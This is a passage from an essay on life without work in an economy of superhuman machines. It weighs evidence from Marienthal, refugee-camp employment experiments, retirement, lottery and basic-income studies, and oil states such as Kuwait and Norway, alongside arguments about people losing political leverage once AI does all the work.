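Nothing on Jahoda's list requires an employer. A choir can supply company, a purpose and a regular time to meet. Marienthal had plenty of clubs that could have done the same, but people left them just when they had the most free time. This counts against the idea that leisure can replace work without much help, though villagers with enough to eat might have behaved differently.

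### A guaranteed job in the same place

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the programme and measured its results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Residents who had been unemployed for at least nine months were eligible. After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and similar jobs, many of them for the municipality. They could also propose projects, and their suggestions included helping elderly residents and restoring furniture. Pay was at least the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for the occupation. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody refused.

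Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and chose one of each pair at random to start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early starters should have been in work and the others were just beginning their training. They also compared the municipality with a weighted mix of similar towns, and the participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

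Average income was about €1,280 a month among the early starters and €888 among those still waiting. The next table gives other results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large between the two groups if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome | Still waiting | Early starters | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3% |
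| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social inclusion | 0.52 | 0.76 | 8% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

All the differences go the way Jahoda would have predicted, but only about twenty people in each group answered these questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence is good for wellbeing and recognition but weak for the structured day that Marienthal's men seemed to miss so badly. Depression and anxiety did not clearly improve.

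The gains in wellbeing lasted. A year later, participants still scored higher than the long-term unemployed in the other towns on a combined measure of the latent functions and pay (0.65 against 0.52), and were more likely to feel that their lives had improved. The difference in social inclusion was small and uncertain. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one because only 30 per cent of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, compared with 77 per cent in Gramatneusiedl.

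In February 2021, participants still waiting for a job already rated their social standing as highly as those who had one, and higher than unemployed people elsewhere rated theirs. Apparently the promise of a job was enough to raise it, which Kasy and Lehner call an anticipation effect. This suggests that standing depends partly on what people expect to become, not only on what they currently do.

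The programme nearly eliminated long-term unemployment among those eligible, with no sign that it took jobs from anyone else. However, participants got both work and more money, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. An extra €392 a month is a 44 per cent rise for someone living on €888, and that alone might make a person happier.

### Cash or work in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. It took place in camps in Bangladesh that house Rohingya refugees, whom the Myanmar military had driven out in 2017. The refugees had no legal right to work. Those in the study typically spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or doing other leisure activities, and often asked aid workers for something to do with their hands. On a standard screening test, 78 per cent of them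 counted as depressed.

The researchers randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering a five-minute survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same survey. The work group earned about the same amount as the cash group, at 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week. Their job was to walk round their part of the camp four times a day and tick off on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took around two and a half hours a day, and the researchers told them that aid organisations would use the information to improve their services. The participants had almost no savings, and 450 taka was enough to at least double what they could consume in a week.

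Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction, into one index. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 units, while cash raised it by 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Life satisfaction rose about as much in the cash group as in the work group, but cash did little for the rest of the index.

On depression alone, work improved scores by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a better score than nearly 60 per cent of it. A year of weekly counselling for mothers in the same camps had improved them by 0.15 standard deviations. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, although the job required neither. These results make it harder to argue that they were just telling their employer what it wanted to hear.

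When the eight weeks were over, the researchers unexpectedly offered the workers one more week. Most were willing to work it without pay (66 per cent according to the abstract, about 70 per cent according to the detailed results). About 55 per cent preferred working the week unpaid to receiving 200 taka, more than a day's wage, for answering a short survey. Nearly all who wanted the extra week completed it.

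Some participants may have hoped that an unpaid week would lead to a paid job later, although the researchers had told them repeatedly that it would not. The researchers had also given half the participants a certificate to show future employers, and the certificate made no difference to wellbeing. Still, aid organisations provide most of the jobs in the camp, so participants had a reason to stay on good terms with one.

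Men seem to have received most of the advantage of work over cash. Their depression scores improved a great deal with work and got slightly worse with cash. Women's scores improved modestly with either. Each participant also ranked themselves from 1 to 10 against the most valued member of their family. Men ranked themselves higher after working and lower after receiving cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Cash, with or without a job, also made women more confident of their right to take part in household decisions.

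Hussam and colleagues suggest that a handout may remind a man that he is failing to provide for his family, whereas for a woman whom nobody expected to earn, the money was a gain without shame. They call this evidence suggestive. Women made up only about 30 per cent of the sample, and all of them had their husbands' permission to take part.

### What the work supplied

The refugees benefited from doing the work, not just from having the title. Their wellbeing fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each additional day since they had last worked. This is evidence against the idea that a paid title would be enough for people in an automated economy.

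Social contact doesn't explain much of the gain. The refugees already talked to about fourteen adults a day, and workers had only about half a conversation more than people in the cash group, mostly on days when they weren't working. Social contact might matter more elsewhere. Hussam and colleagues quote a woman from Marienthal who longed to return to the factory, and "not only for the money", because she felt barely alive when she was alone at home. She presumably had housework that her family needed her to do, but it did not get her out of the house.

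There is surprisingly little evidence that the work helped by relieving idleness. People who had been most idle before the experiment did not gain more than the others. Workers also did not report spending noticeably less time on any other activity. The two and a half hours they worked must have replaced something, but few people in the camp kept track of time closely enough for a survey to detect it. The researchers also gave some workers a calendar with their working days marked, to test whether a more predictable schedule would help, and it did not. Together with the weak result for time structure in Austria, these findings make activity and routine look less important than Jahoda supposed, though a calendar imposes much less routine than fixed factory hours.

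A sense of being useful is the best-supported explanation. Workers' ranking of their own value to their families rose 0.17 standard deviations more than the cash group's, although both groups brought home the same amount. Their ranking within the wider community hardly changed once the researchers allowed for the family ranking. So the feeling of having earned something for people at home probably helped most, rather than the survey's public-spirited purpose. Hussam and colleagues say they can't settle the matter, because they did not vary most of these features at random.

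They also point out that the job was simple. The refugees could have organised something like it themselves but had not. It seems to have mattered that somebody else wanted the work done, checked it and paid for it.

### If nobody had a job

Unemployed people today are usually surrounded by people with jobs. In Marienthal and the camps, being out of work was normal, so they offer a partial test of whether the shame would disappear if everyone were in the same position. Jahoda and colleagues thought the shared misfortune made the village calmer. Party officials agreed that political hostility had eased, and the researchers suspected that a close rural community holds together better than unemployed people scattered through a city. But most of the village was resigned all the same, and a part-time job still did a great deal of good in the camps.

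However, stigma depends on what people expect of one another as well as on how many are out of work. The men of Marienthal had grown up expecting to work in the factory, and Rohingya men still expected to provide for their families. If part of the harm comes from failing to meet such expectations, that part should fade in a generation that grows up without them. Women in the camps gained from cash as well as from work, which gives some reason to hope so. The first generation to lose its jobs would have a harder time, much as Lee Sedol minded losing to a machine more than players who took up Go afterwards did.

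A society with superhuman machines could avoid some of Marienthal's other troubles. It could afford to pay people properly, and it would have no reason to punish anyone for playing the mouth organ, as happened in Marienthal. We can't learn from Marienthal or the camps how people would fare without work if they kept their money and their standing.

Governments could instead go on providing jobs. For each participant, the Austrian programme's extra cost was about equal to the income it added. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) describes research on an older programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put young American men to work on conservation projects during the Great Depression. Taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. It also made them taller, so some of the benefit may have come from regular meals.

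Such jobs would be harder to justify once machines could do them better. People may feel useful only while they believe their work is useful, as Conti argues about vocations. Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which 94 per cent of workers in supposedly useless jobs found their work meaningful, so that belief can survive a good deal of outside scepticism. But the refugees had been told that aid organisations needed their tallies. A few cheap cameras could have counted the neighbours instead, and the experiment doesn't show whether the job would have done as much good for people who knew that.

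## Secure income without a job

The villagers of Marienthal and the refugees in Bangladesh had no work and very little money. A society with superhuman machines could afford to keep everyone comfortable, so people who stop working without becoming poor are better evidence of how life there might go. Pensioners are by far the largest such group. Lottery winners are another, and several American trials have given people enough cash to work a little less.

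### From unemployed to retired

Suppose a German man of 61 retires after two years of unemployment. His days and income stay much the same, but he is now officially a pensioner. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used cases like his to separate the harm of having no work to do from the harm of failing to do what other people expect.

Their data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year and asks them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The 2011 version by Hetschko and colleagues gives detailed figures for 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from a job. All were 50 or over and said they did not intend to work again.

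Among people who retired from a job, average satisfaction was 7.2 both before and after. Among the long-term unemployed, it rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired and stayed up. Catherine Rampell, a journalist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), puts the gain at around 0.3 points, about twice what newlyweds report.

Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which wellbeing has two parts. One depends on a person's goods and free time. The other, *identity utility*, depends on how well the person lives up to what society expects of someone in their category. Society expects healthy people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. The man of 61 therefore stops falling short of that expectation on the day he retires, without having done anything differently. Someone who retires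 from a job meets expectations both before and after, so the theory predicts no change in their identity utility.

Money explains little of the gain. The unemployed group's income rose by about 6 per cent on retirement, but after adjusting for income, health and other circumstances, Hetschko and colleagues found that men still gained about 0.4 points more than similar men who retired from jobs. Women gained clearly only if they had also been unemployed earlier in their lives. The gain also wasn't simply a result of people retiring when their lives were improving anyway. German rules obliged many people on means-tested benefits to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and in a poster, Hetschko and colleagues report an even larger gain among people who had not chosen when to retire.

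A more serious rival explanation is relief at no longer having to satisfy the benefits office, since a pension is for life and doesn't depend on applying for jobs. But between 1986 and 2008, unemployed Germans aged 58 or over could draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so many of them were already free of that pressure.

People who retired from unemployment remained less satisfied than other pensioners, but they had already been less satisfied before losing their last job (6.3 against 7.3). Their final spell of unemployment lowered their satisfaction by about 0.3 points compared with their working years, and a year after they retired there was no sign of a lasting loss. In 2011 Hetschko and colleagues concluded that failing to meet the expectation of work was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. They reasoned that a lack of routine, activity or company could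 not matter much in the long run, because retirement had not restored any of them.

This directly challenges Jahoda's account of what a job provides, but it goes a little too far. When a man retires at 61, many of his friends are retiring too and have more time to see him. He may also have less need for a busy day than he did at 35. The poster's more modest claim, that the loss of identity explains the harm "at least to some extent", is easier to defend.

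### What other people expect

Unemployed people can have fairly pleasant days and still think their lives are going badly. Hetschko and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by Knabe, that compared how long-term unemployed people and workers felt over the course of a day. The unemployed felt sadder than workers doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on things people enjoy, so their average mood was about the same. They were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

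If expectations cause much of this dissatisfaction, unemployment should hurt less where people disapprove of it less. Several studies that Hetschko and colleagues review support this. In Britain, the wellbeing gap between people with and without jobs is smaller in regions where unemployment is higher, and researchers have found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured attitudes more directly, using regional votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. They found that the gap was smaller in regions with less support for the cuts, which they took as a sign of a weaker work ethic.

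The regional comparisons are less convincing than the votes. High unemployment also makes people with jobs afraid of losing them, so the gap between them and the unemployed could shrink because workers feel worse. Still, the comparisons and the retirement results together suggest that much of the harm of unemployment comes from being out of work when most of one's peers are not.

### Retiring from a job

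Pensioners tend to be in worse health than workers, but illness often causes people to retire, so this doesn't show that retirement is bad for them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people's health before and after the state pension age. Many people retire when they reach it, whatever their health, so a change in health around that age is probably due to retirement.

In *Heterogeneous associations of retirement with health and behaviors*, Sato and Noguchi (2025) analysed surveys of 106,927 people aged 50 to 70 in 35 countries. When they compared the same people before and after retirement, retirement seemed to worsen their health. When they used pension ages to estimate its effect, retirement improved people's ratings of their own health by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 56 per cent of it. Women also did better on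 a memory test, exercised more and smoked less. Men showed none of these other gains, and their memory seemed to get worse when Sato and Noguchi looked only at ages 52 to 68.

The evidence on purpose changes in the same way. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that fully retired people felt less purpose in life than people still working. But *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) used incentives in the American pension system to isolate the effect of retiring in a national sample of 8,113 adults, and found a sizeable increase in purpose. Most of the increase came from people of lower social and economic status who had left jobs they disliked.

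These results suggest that ordinary people, whom Keynes worried about most, may be better placed than successful professionals to enjoy free time, at least if their jobs were bad. In the interviews for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, a retired nurse found it odd to no longer be a nurse, because "you are even a nurse when you are not at work". Another participant, who had disliked their job for years, felt no such loss.

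The effect of retirement also varies widely from person to person. Hansson, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Retirement as risk or relief?*, surveyed 5,913 Swedes in their sixties in 2015 and then every year until 2023, though nearly half had dropped out by the end. Going from full-time work to full retirement raised life satisfaction by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations. But if the effects follow a bell curve, their spread implies that satisfaction fell for nearly four people in ten.

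The effect of retiring depended on age and choice. Symptoms of depression fell by about 0.3 standard deviations among people who retired at 61 and rose by about as much among those forced to retire at 69. People who had enjoyed their jobs gained less from retiring, and if they retired at 69 they became somewhat more depressed. People still working at 69 have often stayed because the work matters to them, so they probably resemble those who would mind most if machines took their jobs. Only 6 per cent of the retirees in the study said they had no choice at all about when to stop, whereas automation would give most workers no choice.

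Company seems to help people in retirement. Settels and Böckerman (2025), in *Impact of Retirement on Quality of Life*, followed 9,249 European workers between 2011 and 2015. Retirement went better for those who became more involved with the people close to them over the same period. But enjoying retirement may also make people more inclined to see their friends.

A small amount of work may help too. In Best and Hill's survey, partly retired people felt as much purpose as those still working. This simple comparison doesn't use pension ages to isolate the effect of partial retirement, but it fits Keynes's guess that a three-hour shift would be enough to keep most people contented.

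### Lottery winners

Lottery winners are useful to study because chance decides who wins and, unlike pensioners, they can be any age. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. People who buy more tickets tend to win more, so the researchers compared only players with the same chance of winning a large prize, such as those who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. They then used government records to see what each player earned.

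Winners' annual earnings before tax fell immediately by about 1.1 per cent of the prize and were still lower more than ten years later. Someone who won a million kronor (about $140,000) earned 11,000 kronor less a year, a drop equal to 5.5 per cent of average earnings. Most of the drop came from working fewer hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell, which suggests that few used the money to start a business.

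The lottery results are good evidence that a moderate windfall doesn't make people give up work, but they provide little evidence about whether people would keep working if they had a full income for life. A million kronor was only about five years' average earnings, so most winners still needed a wage. If earnings kept falling at the same rate as prizes grew, it would take a prize of about 18 million kronor for the average winner to stop earning altogether. The largest lump sum in the televised draws that the study covers was 5 million.

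Three of the same economists later surveyed players about how they felt. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that 3,334 people answered in 2016, including just over 400 who had won at least 1.5 million kronor. Large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, even when more than ten years had passed since the win. They also called themselves slightly happier, but this difference could be due to chance.

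It is less clear whether the money improved anything besides life satisfaction, such as mental health, which the survey measured with an index covering anxiety, sleep and whether people felt important. Winners were much more content with their finances but no more content with their health, friends or family. Lindqvist suggests that happiness reflects how people feel at the moment, while satisfaction depends more on whether they have what they think they can ask of life. Similarly, the long-term unemployed are dissatisfied with their lives but have ordinary moods from day to day.

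Part of the winners' satisfaction may come from working less, but the survey can't separate that from the pleasure of having money. Some may also come from being richer than their neighbours, which would be impossible in a society where everyone was equally rich.

### A thousand dollars a month

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often said that people who lose their jobs to AI may need a basic income. He backed a large trial of the idea through the non-profit OpenResearch. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

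*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports the results of a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. The researchers chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. More than 95 per cent of participants took part in the main surveys halfway through and near the end, which is exceptionally high for a study of this length.

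People who received the larger payments worked one to two fewer hours a week than the others and were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar the trial paid out, household income from other sources was about 29 cents lower.

Participants recorded their days in a phone app, and the records showed that most of the time went to leisure. Time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work and self-improvement hardly changed. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. People under 30 may have studied a little more, though that could be chance.

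Many reporters concluded that a guaranteed income makes people "less productive". Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objected that the drop in working hours was slight. Gerena runs UpTogether, a charity that gives people cash, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is right about the size of the drop. If machines did the work, the lost output would hardly matter compared with whether people were better off.

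In the trial's first year, recipients reported higher wellbeing than the control group, on measures that included life satisfaction and everyday mood. In the second year the gain was small enough to be due to chance. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though that difference could also be due to chance. Stress and mental health followed the same pattern.

The lottery winners' satisfaction lasted for more than a decade, while the gain in the trial faded, and there are several possible reasons. The survey of winners focused on prizes of at least 1.5 million kronor, or about $210,000, while the trial paid $36,000 in total. Winners also kept much of their money, so they still had some to rely on later. Trial participants spent nearly all of theirs as it arrived, and may have ended slightly deeper in debt. The first year of the trial also fell during the pandemic,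 when an extra thousand dollars may have been unusually welcome. The fading gain is evidence about a temporary supplement, and a permanent income might do more.

Smaller American trials had less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues mention one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months, and another that gives new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither had a clear effect on employment. A programme in Compton, California, which paid about $450 a month for two years, moderately reduced participants' other income. People seem to cut back on work more when payments are larger, though the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

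In the OpenResearch trial, people who received three years of unconditional cash also came to value work more than the control group did, and to think worse of those who don't work. Most recipients still had jobs, and perhaps they wanted to show that they weren't living off the payments. Whatever the reason, the cash did not weaken the expectation that people should work, which makes unemployment so painful.

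### Whether people need employment

People who retire on a decent pension mostly do at least as well as they did at work, so a job can't be necessary for a good life at 65. For those who were glad to leave, the job may even have been an obstacle to one. Claims that people in general can't flourish without employment are therefore too strong.

But a 25-year-old who would never have a job could not say, as a pensioner can, that they had done their share. Hetschko and colleagues found that this excuse seemed to work even for people whose careers had ended in years of unemployment. Those people, however, had careers to look back on. Germany's early pension for the unemployed, available at 60, was open only to those who had been in the public pension scheme for at least 15 years.

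A government could abolish the pension age and treat everyone as retired from birth, but its citizens might not see themselves that way, given how the trial's participants came to feel about people who don't work. People often disapprove of idleness because somebody else has to work to pay for it. That complaint would no longer apply if machines did the work, although the disapproval might persist for another generation or two.

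Nobody in these studies had a full income for life in a world without jobs. The trial's participants could not live on $1,000 a month, and they knew when it would stop. They searched more for work in the last year. Winners had friends and neighbours who were busy on weekdays, which makes free time less enjoyable than if everyone had it. But they could buy what other people's work provided, and go back to a job if they got bored.

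Many pensioners are also still needed. Settels and Böckerman cite research suggesting that being a grandparent can take the place of roles that older people have lost. A grandmother who collects the children from school every day has an unpaid job that her family would struggle to replace. Her example shows that people can do without an employer, but it leaves open whether they can do without being useful. If a machine could collect the children more reliably, her role would depend on whether they still wanted her to do it.

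## Citizens of oil states

A pensioner can count on next month's payment partly because pensioners vote, and so do their children, whose taxes pay for the pension. Two works from 2025 argue that if machines did all the work, governments would have weaker reasons to support people, who would lose political standing as well as pay. Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments already get most of their money without taxing anyone's work.

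### Why governments look after people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the premise that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they benefit from doing so. A government that depends on taxes collects more when its citizens are skilled, so it builds schools, roads and courts. A company that badly needs programmers gives them high salaries and free meals. People can also threaten a government's hold on power by voting or, in a dictatorship, by revolting.

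Once AI does the work, educating people no longer increases tax revenue. The government can fund itself by taxing AI companies, but a country that taxes them heavily to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. Drago and Laine grant the common reply that parents may always want human teachers, but ask who would still have a reason to pay for the school.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. Governments have needed people as soldiers, police and officials as well as taxpayers. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces loyal, since they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows him. Automated forces would remove that check. This can happen without a plan or a machine rebellion, as each ministry and company replaces people when machines do better. Elections might continue, but if politicians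 asked AI which laws to pass and how to write them, voters would have little left to decide.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines to pay everyone an income would make people safer from the market but more dependent on the state. The government would need less cooperation from its citizens because it would rely less on their taxes, while they would need its goodwill to keep receiving their income.

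*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to them as forecasts, but it matters less here, where the question is what would happen if machines did surpass people.

### Kuwait

Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people. Kuwait is a clear example. The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that government revenue in 2025 was 77.6 per cent of national output, with 70.9 points of that coming from oil and the returns on invested oil money. The state's investment fund held roughly $1 trillion, which is about 640 per cent of a year's output and more than $600,000 for each of Kuwait's roughly 1.5 million citizens.

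Foreigners do most of the work. The Central Statistical Bureau's figures for mid-2025, which Zawya reports, divide the workforce like this:

| Employer | Workers | Share who are Kuwaiti |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 1.75 million | 4.2% |
| Households (domestic workers) | 757,090 | practically none |
| Government | 477,640 | 78.6% |

A year later Kuwaitis made up about 14 per cent of the workforce. In *3.044 Million People in the Kuwaiti Labour Market at the End of June 2026*, Ibrahim (2026) counts 431,385 Kuwaiti workers, fewer than the 465,975 Egyptians and less than half the number of Indians.

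Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government. *441,200 Kuwaiti Employees* (Al-Hattab, 2026) puts the share at three quarters at the end of 2025, while The Times Kuwait, using a different agency's count, puts it at about 80 per cent. The IMF says that the state "employs nearly all Kuwaitis", perhaps because it counts state-owned companies. Years of policies to move citizens into private companies have changed little, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026).

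Kuwait's constitution gives every citizen the right to work and calls work a duty that "personal dignity and public good" require. It also commits the state to help with housing, health care, education and pensions. The state heavily subsidises energy, and government jobs pay much better than private ones. The IMF wants Kuwait to cut the subsidies, cap public hiring and introduce a 5 per cent value-added tax. If Drago and Laine are right, the tax would cost citizens money but give them some leverage over the government.

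### What Kuwaitis think of government work

Kuwaiti citizens generally prefer government work because it is secure and well paid, with shorter hours and lighter responsibilities, according to *Towards a National Jobs Strategy for Kuwait* (Afif, Al-Janahi and colleagues, 2023), a study by the World Bank and Kuwait's planning secretariat. Many expected private companies to offer better salaries and more chances to learn, but still preferred the security of a government job.

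Government employees in the survey were not very satisfied with their jobs. Younger ones were less satisfied than older ones and less clear about their goals at work. One in five employees already owned a business, and two in five would start one if they didn't have to worry about income. The researchers surveyed whoever they could reach, so these figures don't describe Kuwaitis in general.

Government agencies were already overstaffed and under pressure to take on more young people. That probably explains some of the dissatisfaction, though new employees in many countries are unsure what their job is for. The refugees in Bangladesh felt better for doing a small job that they believed aid organisations needed. A clerk who shares one person's work with two colleagues has a paid and respectable job, but he has less reason to believe that anyone needs him to do it.

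Kuwait's government does rely on some of its citizens to produce its income. Kuwaitis make up 93.58 per cent of the oil industry's workforce, according to the Arab Times' *Kuwaitization in oil sector witnesses significant leap* (2026).

### Comfort without much say

Kuwaitis have recently lost a good deal of political power. The Emir dissolved the elected National Assembly in May 2024. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the country's Court of Cassation sentenced several former members to prison over social media posts. One set of cases began when politicians and activists criticised a rule requiring everyone to register their fingerprints and a face scan. Musallam Al-Barrak, a well-known opposition politician, received three years in prison.

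Citizenship in Kuwait has become less secure. In August 2026 the government took political rights away from naturalised citizens and widened the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). The Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) covers the decree that put these changes into law. Euronews' *Kuwait Tightens Its Nationality Law* (2026) reports that a campaign to revoke citizenship has affected thousands of people. People whose housing help and government jobs depend on citizenship have a strong reason not to annoy the government that decides who is a citizen.

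This looks much like what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but two facts complicate the comparison. Kuwaitis elected an assembly for most of the six decades before 2024, while the state already depended on oil revenue, so oil alone can't explain why they lost it. And the foreigners whose labour Kuwait needs most, who build the houses, staff the shops and look after the children, can't vote at all.

Being needed therefore gives people political standing only if they are also hard to replace. An employer in Kuwait can hire another cleaner from abroad, and the government can send the first one home, so cleaners have little power even though the country would be in trouble if they all left at once. This correction strengthens the pessimistic argument, because superhuman machines would make everyone easy to replace.

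### Does oil prevent democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for their wealth and several other differences. He suggested that rulers with oil money can pay for stronger security forces, and can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people demand less of a say in government. Growth from oil may also do less than other kinds of growth to move people into the education and skilled work that help them organise.

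Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might be a monarchy today even without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general, countries did not become less democratic, and if anything they became more so.

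Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long historical record as a whole obscures a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took over the industry, and from then on oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This seems the best reading of the dispute, though it rests on only a few decades of evidence. It also suggests that a lot will depend on who receives the income from AI. A government that owned the machines would be in the same position as an oil state after the 1970s. If private companies kept the profits, citizens might have to worry more about the companies than about the government.

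Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000. Both countries had been desperately poor around 1970, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

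Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine find little comfort in this, because a ruler who gives people welfare out of fear can stop once he no longer fears them, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

### Norway

Norway is the standard example of an oil state that has done well. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the most prosperous in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

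That is encouraging for countries that are already democratic. It is also a reason to strengthen courts, parliaments and the press before machines replace most workers, because people may have less power to demand it afterwards. The size of the fund matters less than these institutions, since Kuwait's fund is worth about twice as much per citizen as Norway's.

Norway has always depended on its people's work. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of government revenue, and most of the rest depends on Norwegians who work, spend and pay tax. The country shows that good institutions can share out a windfall when the government still needs its citizens. Nobody knows whether those institutions would last for generations if the government didn't need its citizens.

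### How good the comparison is

In one respect, the danger from superhuman machines is probably greater than the danger from oil. All oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and most need many foreign workers, but superhuman machines could do all of those jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to educate people for whatever comes next. Drago and Laine argue that this reason would disappear with AI, because AI can't run out.

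The comparison may also be too gloomy because governments already spend a lot on people who will never repay it, such as severely disabled children. Those children's families vote, and so do strangers who think helping them is right. Drago and Laine list moral change since the Enlightenment among the reasons states came to care about people. They expect incentives to outweigh values in the long run, and point to societies whose values changed when their technology did. But the long run could be several generations, long enough for people to write protections into law and get used to defending them.

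Kuwaitis with undemanding jobs still have things to do outside work. Family and religion matter a great deal in Kuwait, and many men spend their evenings at a *diwaniya*, a gathering in someone's reception room where friends and neighbours talk about anything from football to politics. None of this requires anyone to be productive. But political talk loses some of its purpose when there is no parliament to elect and a careless post can lead to prison.

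### Roles that don't go to the most capable

People have votes because they have to live under the laws, so a machine's better judgment would be no more reason to take those votes away than an economist's is now. But voters need the power to remove a government that wants to stay, and a real choice of replacement. They also need an income that the government can't stop because of how they vote. A legal right to a fixed share of the machines' earnings would be safer than a monthly grant at a minister's discretion, although a government that controlled the courts and the army could take away either.

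Jurors, like human judges, would be hard to defend if they made far more mistakes than machines, so they might have to use a machine's analysis. But a jury also forces the state to convince a dozen ordinary people, who can refuse, before it can punish someone. Soldiers and police provide the same check when they won't carry out an order. The jury's check works only if its verdict is binding, because jury service would be merely ceremonial if officials could overturn any acquittal that contradicted the machine's analysis.

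A child wants its own father at bedtime, even if a machine reads the story better. But parents could still lose much of their role without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can offer limitless patience and affection, which tired parents can't. If a machine comforts the child, settles the quarrels and helps with every worry, the parent may become just someone the child lives with and is fond of. To keep the role, parents would have to go on doing some of the difficult parts themselves, including ones a machine does better.

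Ties between neighbours may be easier to lose. People often get to know the family next door because they need a ladder or someone to feed the cat. With a capable machine in every house, nobody would need to ask for such help. They could still ask, and most people like to be asked, but it would take a little more effort without a practical need.

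## Philosophers' proposals for life without useful work

Even if governments kept looking after people whose work they no longer needed, so that everyone had a secure income and a vote that counted, people would still have to decide what to do all day. Philosophers have made several proposals, which are easier to compare with a particular day in mind.

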